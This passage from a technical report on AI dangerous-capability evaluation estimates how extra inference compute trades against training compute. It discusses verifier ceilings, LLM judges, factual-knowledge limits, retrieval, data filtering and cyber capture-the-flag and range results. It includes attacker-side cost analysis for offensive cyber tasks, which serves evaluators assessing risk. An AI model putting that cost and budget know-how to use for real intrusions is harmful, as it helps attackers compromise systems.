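Brown and colleagues also found a regularity in coverage that would help anyone who wants to apply an exchange rate measured on other tasks. Plotted against the number of attempts on a logarithmic scale, coverage for models from the same family follows S-curves of about the same shape, shifted sideways. The horizontal distance between two curves is how many orders of magnitude more attempts the weaker model needs to match the stronger one, so a constant distance means a constant exchange rate in attempts. With an imperfect verifier, the curves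 can level off at different heights, and then no sideways shift can align them.

### A ceiling that more attempts do not raise

Suppose a verifier accepts a right answer with probability $s$ and a wrong one with probability $f$. (This $s$ has nothing to do with the growth in model size used to convert tokens into FLOP.) The user keeps generating answers and hands in the first one that the verifier accepts. Each attempt is right and accepted with probability $ps$, and wrong and accepted with probability $(1-p)f$. After a rejection the user tries again with the same chances. So whenever the first accepted answer arrives, it is right with probability

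$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{accepted})=\frac{ps}{ps+(1-p)f}$$

The number of attempts does not appear. More attempts only make it likelier that the verifier accepts something. With $A=ps+(1-p)f$ for the chance of acceptance on each attempt, the probability of ending up with a right answer within $n$ attempts is

$$\frac{ps}{A}\left(1-(1-A)^n\right)$$

For a hard task with $p=0.05$ and a verifier that accepts 95% of right answers, this gives:

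| Attempts | Coverage | Right answer handed in, $f=0$ | $f=0.01$ | $f=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 39% | 37% | 26% |
| 100 | 99% | 99% | 83% | 33% |
| No limit | 100% | 100% | 83% | 33% |

The model produces 19 wrong answers for every right one, so a verifier that catches nine wrong answers in ten still lets about two of the 19 through, and wrong answers outnumber right ones among those it accepts. If the verifier accepts a fraction $s$ of right answers and $f$ of wrong ones, it multiplies the odds that an answer is right by $s/f$. Raising the share of right answers from 5% to 90% means raising the odds from 1:19 to 9:1, which requires $s/f=171$. If $s$ is 0.95, the verifier can accept only about one wrong answer in 180.

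Most of this effect appears only at larger budgets. The verifiers with $f=0$ and $f=0.01$ are two points apart after 10 attempts and 16 apart after 100. *ROC-N-Reroll* (Dorner et al., 2026) proves more generally that accuracy depends on the verifier's ROC curve, which plots $s$ against $f$ as the verifier becomes stricter or more lenient, and that results at low compute generally cannot predict performance at high compute. An evaluator who measures an inference slope over the first ten attempts may therefore miss a ceiling just beyond them.

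The exchange rate rises abruptly near the ceiling. If a stronger model is right 30% of the time in a single unchecked attempt, the weaker model in the table needs 8 attempts to match it with a perfect verifier ($f=0$) or a nearly perfect one ($f=0.01$), and 15 with $f=0.1$. If the stronger model is right 35% of the time, the weaker one needs 9 attempts with $f=0$ and 10 with $f=0.01$, but with $f=0.1$ no number of attempts is enough.

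In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024), Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan used the unit tests of HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, as the verifier, and a much longer set of tests to establish which programs really worked. For several weaker models, programs that passed the original tests were correct less often than a single attempt by GPT-4o, so those models could not have matched GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts.

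Stroebl and colleagues then gave a correct program 1 point and deducted up to 8 for a faulty one that was accepted. The best number of attempts was often below 10, even though the attempts themselves carried no penalty, and for some weak models it was zero. Tasks that take many attempts tend to be hard ones, where $p$ is small and an accepted answer is most likely to be wrong. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) describes the same effect in selecting training data, where more sampling produces passing but wrong solutions to more of the hard problems.

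The ceiling applies to resampling, which doesn't change $p$. Longer reasoning can raise $p$, which also raises the ceiling. This is one reason to be careful about applying results from 2024, when most models answered briefly, to models trained to reason at length.

Training compute changes $f$ as well as $p$. Iyengar found that the share of wrong programs that passed HumanEval's original tests rose from 1.5% for a weak model, Vicuna-7B, to 31% for GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues instead measured the share of accepted programs that were wrong, and found that it was lower for stronger models. These findings can both be true because a stronger model's mistakes are harder to catch, but it makes far fewer of them. For example, if the verifier accepts every right answer ($s=1$), a model that is right 10% of the time with $f=0.015$ has 88% of its accepted answers right, and one that is right 90%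 of the time with $f=0.31$ has 97%. An exchange rate compares models of different strength, so an evaluator has to measure the verifier separately on each.

### Checking without an answer key

Many open-ended tasks have no equivalent of a unit test. Without one, a user can still take a vote among several answers, but only if a program can count them, as it can with numbers or letters. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026) lists healthcare and engineering design as fields that lack easy automatic checks. The usual substitute is a language model that judges each answer.

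Iyengar analysed the verdicts of eight such judges on answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH. A judge picked at random accepted 93% of the right answers and 51% of the wrong ones, so $s/f$ was only 1.8. At those rates, a model that is right 5% of the time would have a ceiling of 9%.

More judging didn't help, because the judges made the same mistakes. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Taking the majority of nine calls raised the acceptance rate to 95.5% for right answers and 53.4% for wrong ones. Let $T_k$ and $F_k$ be the rates at which a majority of $k$ calls accepts right and wrong answers. Extra calls lower the ceiling for a task when $F_k/F_1 > T_k/T_1$, which was true for 61% of the MATH-500 problems.

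The same procedure worked on GPQA, where nine calls cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and added 4.8 points of accuracy at 64 attempts. Another method worked on mathematics but failed on GPQA. Choosing the answer with the highest combined score from many judges and reward models gave 86% to 93% on MATH-500, compared with about 81% for the judges alone, but only about 43% on GPQA, which was worse than a single call to one judge. Because a selection method that works on mathematics can fail even on science questions with known answers, an evaluator has little reason to assume that it will work on a hazardous task without known answers.

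Extra attempts can increase error when the judge is poor. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (Halder and Pehlevan, 2026) studied a simplified statistical model in which a judge, whose standard for a right answer may be wrong, chooses among $k$ attempts. If that standard is close enough to the truth, error keeps falling as $k$ grows, but if it is badly wrong, error falls at first and then rises, because a larger pool is more likely to contain an answer that fits the judge's bias. In the paper's experiments with small language models on school mathematics, error was also lowest at an intermediate $k$.

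In the same analysis, the exchange rate between training and inference depends on how hard the task is. When the judge is perfect and the task is easy enough, making ten times as many attempts reduces error far more than training on ten times as much data. That advantage shrinks as the task gets harder. The model analysed is a linear regression, so the result supports the direction of the effect but is weak evidence of its size in a large language model.

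### Six models at larger budgets, with and without feedback

In a June 2026 study, McFadyen and colleagues at AISI compared the effect of extra tokens when a model finds out whether its answers are right with the effect when it does not. They tested three Claude Opus models from Anthropic (4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three GPT models from OpenAI (5, 5.2 and 5.4), all released between May 2025 and March 2026.

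The main experiment used five benchmarks. TerminalBench consists of practical command-line tasks, and SWE-Bench Pro requires changes to real software projects. On these two and FrontierMath, the models could run code, and a program scored the results. On Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench, the models had no tools, and another language model, GPT-4o-mini, graded the answers. The study also reused earlier runs on two cyber benchmarks, where most curves were still rising at the largest budget.

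All the models worked in the same simple loop of reasoning, acting and reading the result. When the history grew past 130,000 tokens, a summary replaced its earlier part. A model could submit up to 999 answers in one run, and after each one it was prompted to refine the answer or try something different. The run ended if a separate model judged that three or more submissions in a row meant the same thing. In the no-feedback condition, the model was told only that its answer had been saved. Under oracle feedback, it was told whether the answer was right, or on HealthBench how many points it had earned, and a fully correct answer also ended the run. Each model made five runs per task in each condition.

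McFadyen and colleagues then compared performance at the usual published budget, or the top of its range, with performance at their own cap. The last column below gives the gain per order of magnitude of tokens added.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Cap (tokens) | Gain in points | Gain per OOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
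| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

The gains are averages over the models and both conditions. The paper doesn't specify whether the ± figures are standard deviations or standard errors, but for FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam they are almost as large as the gains. FrontierMath has only 12 problems here, each worth 8.3 points, so the average gain was about one and a half problems.

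Feedback made the largest difference on Humanity's Last Exam. The share of runs with a right answer rose by 25.2 points between the first submission and the end of the run with feedback, and by 9.3 points without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. The other benchmarks showed somewhat larger gains with feedback (7.5 against 5.3 on FrontierMath, for example), but the effect on eventual success was not statistically significant.

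On Humanity's Last Exam, a model has no way to test a short answer, so it soon settles on one. In 98% of the runs without feedback, the model began to repeat itself long before it had used up its tokens. With feedback, the model kept looking, and its results improved for about 13 submissions. On FrontierMath, where a model can test a conjecture by running code, most of the improvement came within three submissions, with or without feedback. The model probably does some of the checking itself during the run, which would make outside feedback less necessary.

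The no-feedback condition credits a run if any of its submissions was right, so it doesn't show what a user without a verifier would get. Both conditions measure coverage, and the gap between 25.2 and 9.3 points reflects how much feedback helps the search, not how much it helps in choosing the answer. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one, and did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro.

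The grader also works as a verifier, and does far better than the judges on MATH-500. When its grades were checked against those of two stronger models, GPT-4o-mini had accepted 1 of 2,186 wrong answers on Humanity's Last Exam and rejected 22 of 184 right ones. This gives $f=0.0005$ and $s=0.88$, enough to raise a model's accuracy from 5% to 99%. The judges, models and questions differ between the two cases, but the grader presumably did better mainly because it had the reference answer, which an attacker asking a new question would not have.

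Even a good grader can inflate a score if a model gets enough attempts. If the grader accepts a wrong answer with probability $f=0.0005$, it could mark up to 0.5% of unsolved tasks as solved after 10 attempts and 4.9% after 100. At $f=0.01$, it could mark up to 63% as solved after 100 attempts. An evaluator who raises the budget to match a determined attacker therefore has to check the grader again.

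### Where the simple explanation fails

On the five benchmarks, whether a task could be checked only partly explained whether extra inference helped. Programs can check work on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, yet scores there rose little, while scores on Humanity's Last Exam rose 8.3 points with a larger budget even without feedback.

The starting point explains much of this. Published evaluations already allow up to 7.3 million tokens on TerminalBench and 16 million on SWE-Bench Pro, so the study's caps added only 0.14 and 0.27 OOM. But AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that going from 1 to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. Per OOM, TerminalBench's slope at the top of its range is not far below FrontierMath's, although an estimate over such a short range is uncertain. All six models were still improving at the cap. SWE-Bench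 Pro looks flatter, at about one point per OOM.

On HealthBench, resubmission added 14.2 points on average, almost as much as on SWE-Bench Pro, while the larger token budget added only 0.3. This is partly because models made 90% of the gain from resubmission within three submissions, and three short answers to a medical question probably fit within the usual 16,000 tokens.

The two figures also use different scales. The 0.3 is a change in HealthBench's own score, whereas the 14.2 comes from counting an answer as a success if it scores above 0.38, the median. A small improvement in score can raise many answers above 0.38.

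McFadyen and colleagues calculated the effect of spending the same total token budget on ten short, separate runs instead of a single long one. The share of tasks with at least one success rose from 50% to 78% on HealthBench and from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but by only 3 points on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro. For HealthBench's medical questions, the inference slope is close to zero when extra tokens extend one run and quite steep when they are used for new runs.

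Some of the gain on HealthBench may come from random grading errors. The differences between the grader's scores and the consensus of two stronger judges had a standard deviation of 0.24, on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 1. McFadyen and colleagues argue that these errors cancel out because they go both ways about equally often. That would be true for an average of all the answers, but taking the best of ten attempts tends to select answers that were scored too high, so the noise can still inflate the result. A user would also need a way to tell which of the ten answers was best.

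According to the study, a flat curve should not be read as a limit of the model. The curve may be flat because HealthBench depends on knowledge that the models lack, because its grader cannot recognise further improvement, or because the simple loop suits the benchmark badly. The stopping rule also ended every no-feedback run on HealthBench because the model was repeating itself, before the run had used its 10 million tokens. The curve therefore shows the effect of allowing the models to use more tokens, and it remains unknown what a different method could achieve by using them.

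Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, show how much the inference method can matter. They tested eight open models on GPQA and on AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students. Widening a beam search, which keeps several partial answers and extends the most probable, left accuracy flat or lowered it. An evaluator who tried only beam search would have recorded an inference slope of zero or less in mathematics, even though some of the best-known gains from inference are in that field.

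Longer reasoning was associated with higher accuracy in one model and lower accuracy in another. On hard problems, Qwen3-32B's longer answers were right 45% of the time and its shorter ones 22%. DeepSeek-R1's longer answers were right 48% of the time and its shorter ones 61%.

### A third variable in the exchange rate

The one-factor assumption uses a single ability $A(T,I)$, which does not account for the verifier. Humanity's Last Exam provides a clean test of the verifier's effect, because the same models answered the same questions with and without feedback on whether they were right, so difficulty and sensitivity were identical. Raising the budget from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added 15.5 points with feedback (± 12.3) and 8.3 without (± 7.5). The inference slope was therefore about 1.9 times as steep with feedback.

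Converting that into a difference in exchange rate requires the training slope in each condition, which the study didn't measure. It did compare older and newer models, and the difference between them was about the same with and without feedback. If feedback doesn't change the training slope either, $r$ is 1.9 times as high without feedback. This figure is rough because of the wide spread across models, and it applies only to coverage. The MATH results suggest a much larger difference for someone who also has to choose an answer.

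For a user with twenty times the evaluator's tokens, the rule of thumb $q=0.7$ gave a margin of 8 times the training compute. If that rule reflects tasks with a good verifier and the hazardous task has none, dividing $q$ by 1.9 reduces the margin to about 3 times, so using the higher value would be overcautious. Taking a rate from questions that nobody can check and applying it to a task with a reliable signal of success, such as a captured flag in a cyber exercise, would be dangerous because the margin would be too small.

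A weaker version of the assumption might hold if ability also depends on a third variable, the quality of checking. A rate could then carry over between domains where checking is about equally good, both in the signals a model receives while it works and in the user's ability to choose among finished answers. A laboratory experiment can provide either kind of check, but it takes time and money. The inference method would also have to match, because long runs and separate attempts affect HealthBench scores so differently.

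The lack of a verifier may also be temporary. In a small pilot, McFadyen and colleagues had a language model choose among the submissions. On some benchmarks, this recovered much of the performance lost when only the models' first or last answer counted. An evaluator who assumes that an attacker cannot recognise a good answer is also assuming that no model available to the attacker can, which may stop being true as models improve.

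An evaluator can test that claim without measuring an exchange rate by collecting answers that experts have already marked, giving them to the kind of judge an attacker could use, and counting how many right and wrong ones it accepts. Iyengar used 32 attempts per task for this and could usually choose a nearly optimal way to divide compute between generating and checking. On GPQA, however, averaging $s$ and $f$ over all the tasks predicted a gain of 10.0 points from extra judging at 64 attempts, when the real gain was 4.8, because the judges' error rates varied with the difficulty of the question. Using each task's own error rates gave a prediction of 4.6 points.

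## Checking whether the task needs facts the model lacks

A verifier can pick out a right answer only if the model has produced one. The earlier example of a task that is nine-tenths facts, with an $r$ of 10, assumed that longer thinking adds nothing to the facts a model learned in training. Experiments on factual questions suggest that the rate can be higher than 10.

### Longer thinking on factual questions

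In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) tested 14 reasoning models without search or other tools. The paper, which they have since revised, uses three benchmarks. SimpleQA asks for single facts on subjects from science to television, FACTS Parametric has questions like those people type into search engines, and FRAMES requires a model to combine several facts. Depending on the model, they lengthened the reasoning by raising an effort setting, increasing the thinking budget, or inserting the word "Wait" whenever the model tried to stop. They told most of the models to answer only when sure, so a reply could be right, wrong or "I don't know".

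For most models, accuracy did not consistently improve with more reasoning. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest effort as at its lowest, but its accuracy hardly changed on any of the benchmarks. GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b gained 3 to 5 points on FRAMES between low and medium effort, but nothing more at high effort, although their reasoning more than doubled in length. Google's two Gemini 2.5 models gained over 6 points on SimpleQA when their budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, because the smaller budget had cut their reasoning short, but they gained nothing more at 2,048 tokens.

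Voting among separate attempts did little better. Using 15 times the compute left o3-mini's accuracy unchanged and raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 4 points on SimpleQA, or about 3.4 points per tenfold increase in compute.

Several models also gave more wrong answers at higher effort. On SimpleQA, the share of questions that gpt-oss-20b got wrong rose by 25 percentage points from low to high effort, and 95% of the new errors were on questions it had declined to answer at low effort. In one example, the model tentatively suggested a year, invented supporting details, and ended up fairly sure of a wrong answer. A user who could not check the answer would pay for more tokens and be worse off.

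Some thinking is still much better than none. With almost no reasoning, GPT-5 answered 20% of SimpleQA and 15% of FRAMES correctly. It answered 41% of SimpleQA with an average of 477 reasoning tokens, and 65% of FRAMES with an average of 675. Part of the gain came from trying more questions, since with almost no reasoning it had declined three quarters of FRAMES. The inference slope is therefore steep over the first few hundred tokens and close to zero afterwards. An evaluator who already lets a reasoning model think is on the flat part. There, $r$ is very large and $q$ is near zero, as long as more training would still add facts.

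### Why more thinking cannot supply a missing fact

Zhao and colleagues explain the flat part with information theory. They consider arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday, which nobody can work out from other facts. Without evidence, all 365 dates are about equally likely, and knowing other people's birthdays doesn't help.

Call the right answer $X$ and the number of candidates $m$. Training leaves some information about $X$ in the model $M$, possibly none. At the time of use, the model produces a transcript $W$, which can be one long chain of reasoning or many separate attempts, and a final answer $Y$ that depends only on the question and $W$. So anything $Y$ reveals about $X$ has to pass along a chain:

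$$X\rightarrow M\rightarrow W\rightarrow Y$$

Let $J$ be mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. The data-processing inequality, a standard theorem, says that no step in such a chain can add information about where it started:

$$J(X;Y)\le J(X;W)\le J(X;M)$$

A second theorem, Fano's inequality, turns this into a limit on accuracy:

$$\Pr(Y=X)\le\frac{J(X;M)+1}{\log_2 m}$$

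The right-hand side does not include the length of the transcript, so more tokens can bring a model closer to the limit but cannot raise it. Raising the limit requires changing the model.

If the training data never mentioned the birthday, then $J(X;M)=0$, and since $\log_2 365$ is about 8.5, the formula limits accuracy to at most 12%. The model's actual accuracy would be lower, at best 1 in 365, because it can only guess. With a million candidates, the formula's limit is 5%. If the training data revealed only the month, the model has about 3.6 of the 8.5 bits and can be right at most about 1 time in 30, however many tokens it spends thinking.

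The argument does not cover facts that a model can derive. The product of two large numbers has a huge number of candidates, but the model can calculate it from rules it has learned, so more computation helps. The argument also does not apply when the weights hold a fact that the model fails to recall when it answers with little reasoning. Better recall of such facts probably explains much of GPT-5's gain from its first few hundred tokens.

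It also assumes that the model gets no new information from outside, but a verifier supplies some. Each rejected date rules out one candidate, so a user who could easily check every guess would find the birthday within 365 attempts. Missing facts and poor checking therefore make each other worse. If the model lacks one fact, extra inference compute may still solve the task when there are few candidates and each is quick and easy to test. It probably won't if there are many candidates or each test is a laboratory experiment.

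### What a search tool changes

A model that can search also gets information from outside. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find. With a search tool, more inference compute raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without the tool, using nearly twenty times as many reasoning tokens didn't improve accuracy and raised the share of wrong answers by more than 10 percentage points.

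The model and the questions were the same, so $r$ depends on the tools allowed. An evaluator who tested only without search would find a $q$ of about zero and conclude that no safety margin is needed for users with larger budgets, even though a user with a search engine could gain 12 points. The flat HealthBench curve that McFadyen and colleagues found calls for the same caution, because their models had no tools on that benchmark.

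Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025), in *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*, measured how much extra training compute would match the benefit of retrieval. They trained five models, with $5.6\times10^{21}$ to $7.3\times10^{23}$ FLOP, then let each look up passages in the collection of text it had trained on. They fitted an S-curve to the models' unaided scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and used it to estimate how much training compute a model would need to match the retrieval score unaided. On average, retrieval improved scores as much as multiplying training compute by about five, or 0.7 OOM.

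The multiplier rose from 5.3 for the smallest model to 7.2 for the next, then fell to 2.9 for the largest. Fang and colleagues take the initial rise as a sign that retrieval benefits from a better model. The rise may just be scatter, because they compared a point on the fitted curve with each model's actual compute, and the models' scores lie slightly off the curve. If both scores are read from the curve, the multiplier starts at 7.8, drops to 4.9 and levels off at about 4.

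Retrieval also makes training compute matter less. Between the smallest and largest models, MMLU scores rose by about 13 points per OOM of training compute without retrieval and about 10 with it. Part of the difference is because scores with retrieval are closer to the maximum. A flatter training slope lowers $r$ even if the inference slope stays the same.

A single lookup did not noticeably change the inference slope. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, majority voting on MMLU was equivalent to 2.1 times the training compute without retrieval and 2.3 times with it. Retrieval there adds a fixed gain. With the search tool on BrowseComp-Plus, however, the model could keep searching, so it could use extra tokens to gather more evidence. Evaluators should therefore treat a fixed set of reference passages and an agent with a search engine as separate conditions.

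The bonus depends heavily on the questions. With retrieval, the same Llama model went from 1.5% to 74.0% on SimpleQA, where Wikipedia contains over 70% of the answers. On GPQA, whose questions were designed to resist web search, it gained 7.7 points in physics, 2.2 in chemistry and 0.5 in biology. Yet the smallest of the five trained models gained 16.9 points in virology, one of its ten most improved MMLU subjects. An evaluator therefore can't predict whether retrieval will help just from knowing that a task is biological.

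### Trading training data against a library

Retrieval helped in those experiments even though the models had already trained on the text. In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested how much of retrieval's benefit depends on the text being new to the model. They trained models of 30 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens and attached searchable libraries of different sizes. For the larger models, a library of text from the training data gave 72% to 92% of the benefit of a library of unseen text. The facts a model lacks therefore include many it has read but not retained, so a document's presence in the training data is weak evidence that its contents are in the weights.

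Small libraries gave most of the benefit. With one library token per model parameter, the median gain was 91% of the largest that Singh and colleagues observed. Above about five training tokens per parameter, each library token replaced several training tokens. Models trained by the Chinchilla rule get about 20 training tokens per parameter, well above that level.

The total gain from those replacements can be smaller than it sounds. Suppose a model has trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and its library has one token per parameter, each of which replaces five training tokens. The library is then equivalent to 25% more training data, or 0.1 OOM more training compute at a fixed model size. Singh and colleagues based the exchange rate on the probability that a model assigns to the right answer, which improved most for small, lightly trained models. However, accuracy on most of the multiple-choice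 tests improved more for large, heavily trained models. These are the models an evaluator worries about, so the probability-based exchange rate may understate how much retrieval helps them.

Neither study gives an exchange rate between training and inference compute. Fang and colleagues expressed the value of retrieval in training compute but did not compare this with the extra inference compute it requires. Singh and colleagues compared two uses of text, and the number of tokens in their library does not measure inference compute, because their models read only five passages per question regardless of the library's size.

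### When developers remove the facts

Developers sometimes remove hazardous material from the training data. This makes a model less capable in the hazardous domain for the same training compute, but does not affect its mathematical ability.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this with biology in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, which is about $2.3\times10^{22}$ FLOP per model. They trained one on unfiltered data. For the others, they used automatic filters to remove documents that looked relevant to biological threats, up to 9% of the total, and replaced them with other text. They then tested the models on harmless questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge. The filtered models scored about as well as chance when they could not compare the answer options side by side. Filtering did not lower their scores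 on unrelated subjects.

On 1,000 further questions, the filtered models did well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, as did the unfiltered model. This tests reading, and a real user would have to find the passage first. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that a person with a suitable search tool could use that tool directly, so the model might add little. Still, the result suggests that filtering removes facts but leaves the ability to reason about them largely intact.

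Filtering leaves $r$ unchanged if it lowers ability by the same amount at every level of training compute, because it then acts like extra difficulty. If the missing facts stay missing however long the model trains on other text, the training slope falls and $r$ changes. O'Brien and colleagues trained models of one size on one amount of data, so we can't tell from their results which of these happens.

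A cybersecurity comparison by the Chinese developer Moonshot AI comes closer. Its Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, is the earlier model K3 with much more compute spent on the later stages of training, according to the company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. For the released model, the company removed security-related data from two of those stages and kept general coding tasks (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). On the company's own hacking test, K3 scored 33.3%, a version of the new model trained with the security-related data scored 90.5%, and the released model scored 81% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

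The later training therefore added 57 points with the security data and 48 without it, or 83% as much. Differences in scores shrink near 100%. Log-odds correct for this, and by that measure the gain without the data was 73% as large. If the two versions had the same training compute and respond equally to inference compute, removing the data lowered $r$ for hacking to between 73% and 83% of its former value. A $q$ of 0.7 would then rise to between 0.84 and 0.96. For the user with twenty times the evaluator's tokens, the margin would grow from 8 times the training compute to between 12 and 18 times.

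The effect is smaller than in biology, probably because much of what hacking requires can be learned from general coding practice. The scores measure success within three attempts. If all the tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, the released model would need only about 4.3 attempts, rather than three, to match the other version, an increase of 0.15 OOM. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so the true number is likely higher.

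Developers can also select training data to improve a model at particular tasks. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) compares data selection methods by how much compute each saves. Choosing documents that resemble the target benchmarks saved the most on average. A developer who selected data for mathematics and code this way while filtering out biology would widen the gap between the domains more than filtering alone would.

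### Which way the rate moves

An evaluator who borrows a rate from mathematics could be wrong in either direction:

| Hazardous task | Training slope | Inference slope | $r$ | $q$ | Margin borrowed from mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs arbitrary facts, no tools or verifier | Positive | Near zero | Very high | Near zero | Too large |
| Needs facts that an agent can look up | Positive but flatter | Positive | Lower than without tools | Higher than without tools | Could be too large or too small |
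| Needs filtered facts, no tools or verifier | Possibly near zero | Near zero | Cannot be measured | Cannot be measured | Has no clear meaning |
| Needs filtered facts that an agent can look up | Possibly near zero | Positive | Low | High | Too small |
| Needs a skill that filtering only weakens | Somewhat lower | Probably unchanged | Somewhat lower | Somewhat higher | Somewhat too small |

The most troublesome case is facts that were filtered out of the training data but that an agent can look up. If more training compute hardly improves a model in the domain, even a modest gain from searching is equivalent to an enormous amount of training. The margin is then many orders of magnitude, even though the task has not become much more dangerous, and it would be better for the evaluator to report the score at the larger budget.

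To find out which row applies, an evaluator can run the task at a low and a high token budget, each with and without search. If the score rises with the budget only when search is available, the model probably lacks facts the task needs. If search doesn't help, the evaluator can give the model the relevant passages to see whether it failed to find the information or failed to use it.

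## Comparing with measurements on cyber tasks

Cybersecurity is the hazardous domain with the most data on inference compute, and it resembles the programming tasks behind some of the published exchange rates. An agent that runs a command can usually see at once whether it worked, and it can inspect the target to learn facts its training didn't cover. Extra inference compute should therefore help here if it helps in any hazardous domain.

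Evaluators mostly use two kinds of test, capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges and cyber ranges. In a CTF challenge, the model has to exploit a security weakness in a small, isolated system to reveal a hidden piece of text, the flag. It passes if it finds the flag and fails otherwise. A cyber range is a simulated network in which the model has to complete a long chain of steps, each of which makes the next possible, and it gets credit for each step. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a range called The Last Ones, which has 32 steps and about 20 computers. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it.

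### Success against the logarithm of tokens

In March 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular published results from their private cyber tests, which they ran with unusually large budgets. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, where a turn is one cycle of acting and reading the result. Both condensed the history of each attempt as it grew, and both compared models released in November 2025 with older ones.

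Each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. As an illustration, AISI suggests that a model with 5% success at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, which is 18 points per tenfold increase in tokens, or 5.4 per doubling. Recent models made productive use of 10 to 50 times the usual budgets. Older models also gained from more tokens, but less at the largest budgets.

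The straight line probably reflects the mix of tasks as well as the models. Larger budgets let models solve more tasks, and 8% of the tasks in AISI's suite needed between 10 and 50 million tokens. A suite with a larger share of such tasks would have a steeper curve over that range. An exchange rate can still be valid, because the same mix affects the training slope, but both slopes must come from the same suite.

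The June study by McFadyen and colleagues includes curves for ten models on 71 of AISI's CTF tasks. The models had five attempts at each task and were told whether they had succeeded, but got no hints about partial progress. All ten curves were still rising at 50 million tokens, though the bar for "rising" was low: a gain of at least 1 point per order of magnitude over the last doubling. On The Last Ones, with a cap of 100 million tokens, three of five models were still improving. The other two were the oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had stalled early in the attack, and the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, which had levelled off after completing most of the steps.

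Newer models solved more of the CTF tasks, solved them more reliably, and used fewer tokens on the tasks they could solve. A larger budget and a newer model therefore have partly different effects, even when they produce the same average score.

### What a success costs

AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Irregular's runs averaged under $1 on easier challenges, up to $20 on most hard ones, and close to $100 on a few. Since many runs fail, Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If $C(B)$ is the average cost of a run with budget $B$ and $P(B)$ is its success rate, the cost per success is $C(B)/P(B)$.

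On hard challenges, both organisations found that this cost falls at first as the budget grows and then rises again. With a tiny budget almost every run fails, and with a very large one the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that have already gone wrong. The logarithmic rule gives a rough idea of where the lowest point is. If every run used its whole budget, $C$ would be proportional to $B$, and the cost per success would be lowest where

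$$\frac{dP}{d\ln B}=P$$

At that point the success rate equals the slope per factor of $e$ (about 2.7). For AISI's illustrative model, the slope of 18 points per OOM is about 8 points per factor of $e$, so the budget that uses the fewest tokens per success is about 3 million tokens, where the success rate is 8%. Each success would then take about 37 million tokens, compared with 167 million at the 50 million limit. The real difference would be smaller, because successful runs stop early.

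AISI suggests using the cheapest point to choose an evaluation budget. That budget seems right for an attacker who can move between many interchangeable targets, but too low for one who needs to get into a particular system. The 8% average can include tasks with no chance of success at 3 million tokens, and a short run will not solve those however many times it is restarted.

The cost also depends heavily on the model. AISI estimates that a range run of 100 million tokens costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The last two are open-weight models, which anyone can download. On tasks that DeepSeek V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 both always solved, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. But on The Last Ones, DeepSeek V4-Pro made less progress than Sonnet 4.5 with the same number of tokens. An attacker could buy 71 DeepSeek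 V4-Pro runs for the price of one Opus run, but would gain nothing from the lower price if they all stalled at the same step.

### Task length and token budgets

AISI also measures capability by the length of task a model can complete. It assigns each CTF task the time a human expert would need, $h$. For over a third of the tasks AISI timed real experts, and for the rest it relied on expert estimates. It then fits a curve of roughly this form to a model's successes and failures:

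$$P(h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-b\ln h)}},\qquad h_{80}=e^{(a-\ln 4)/b}$$

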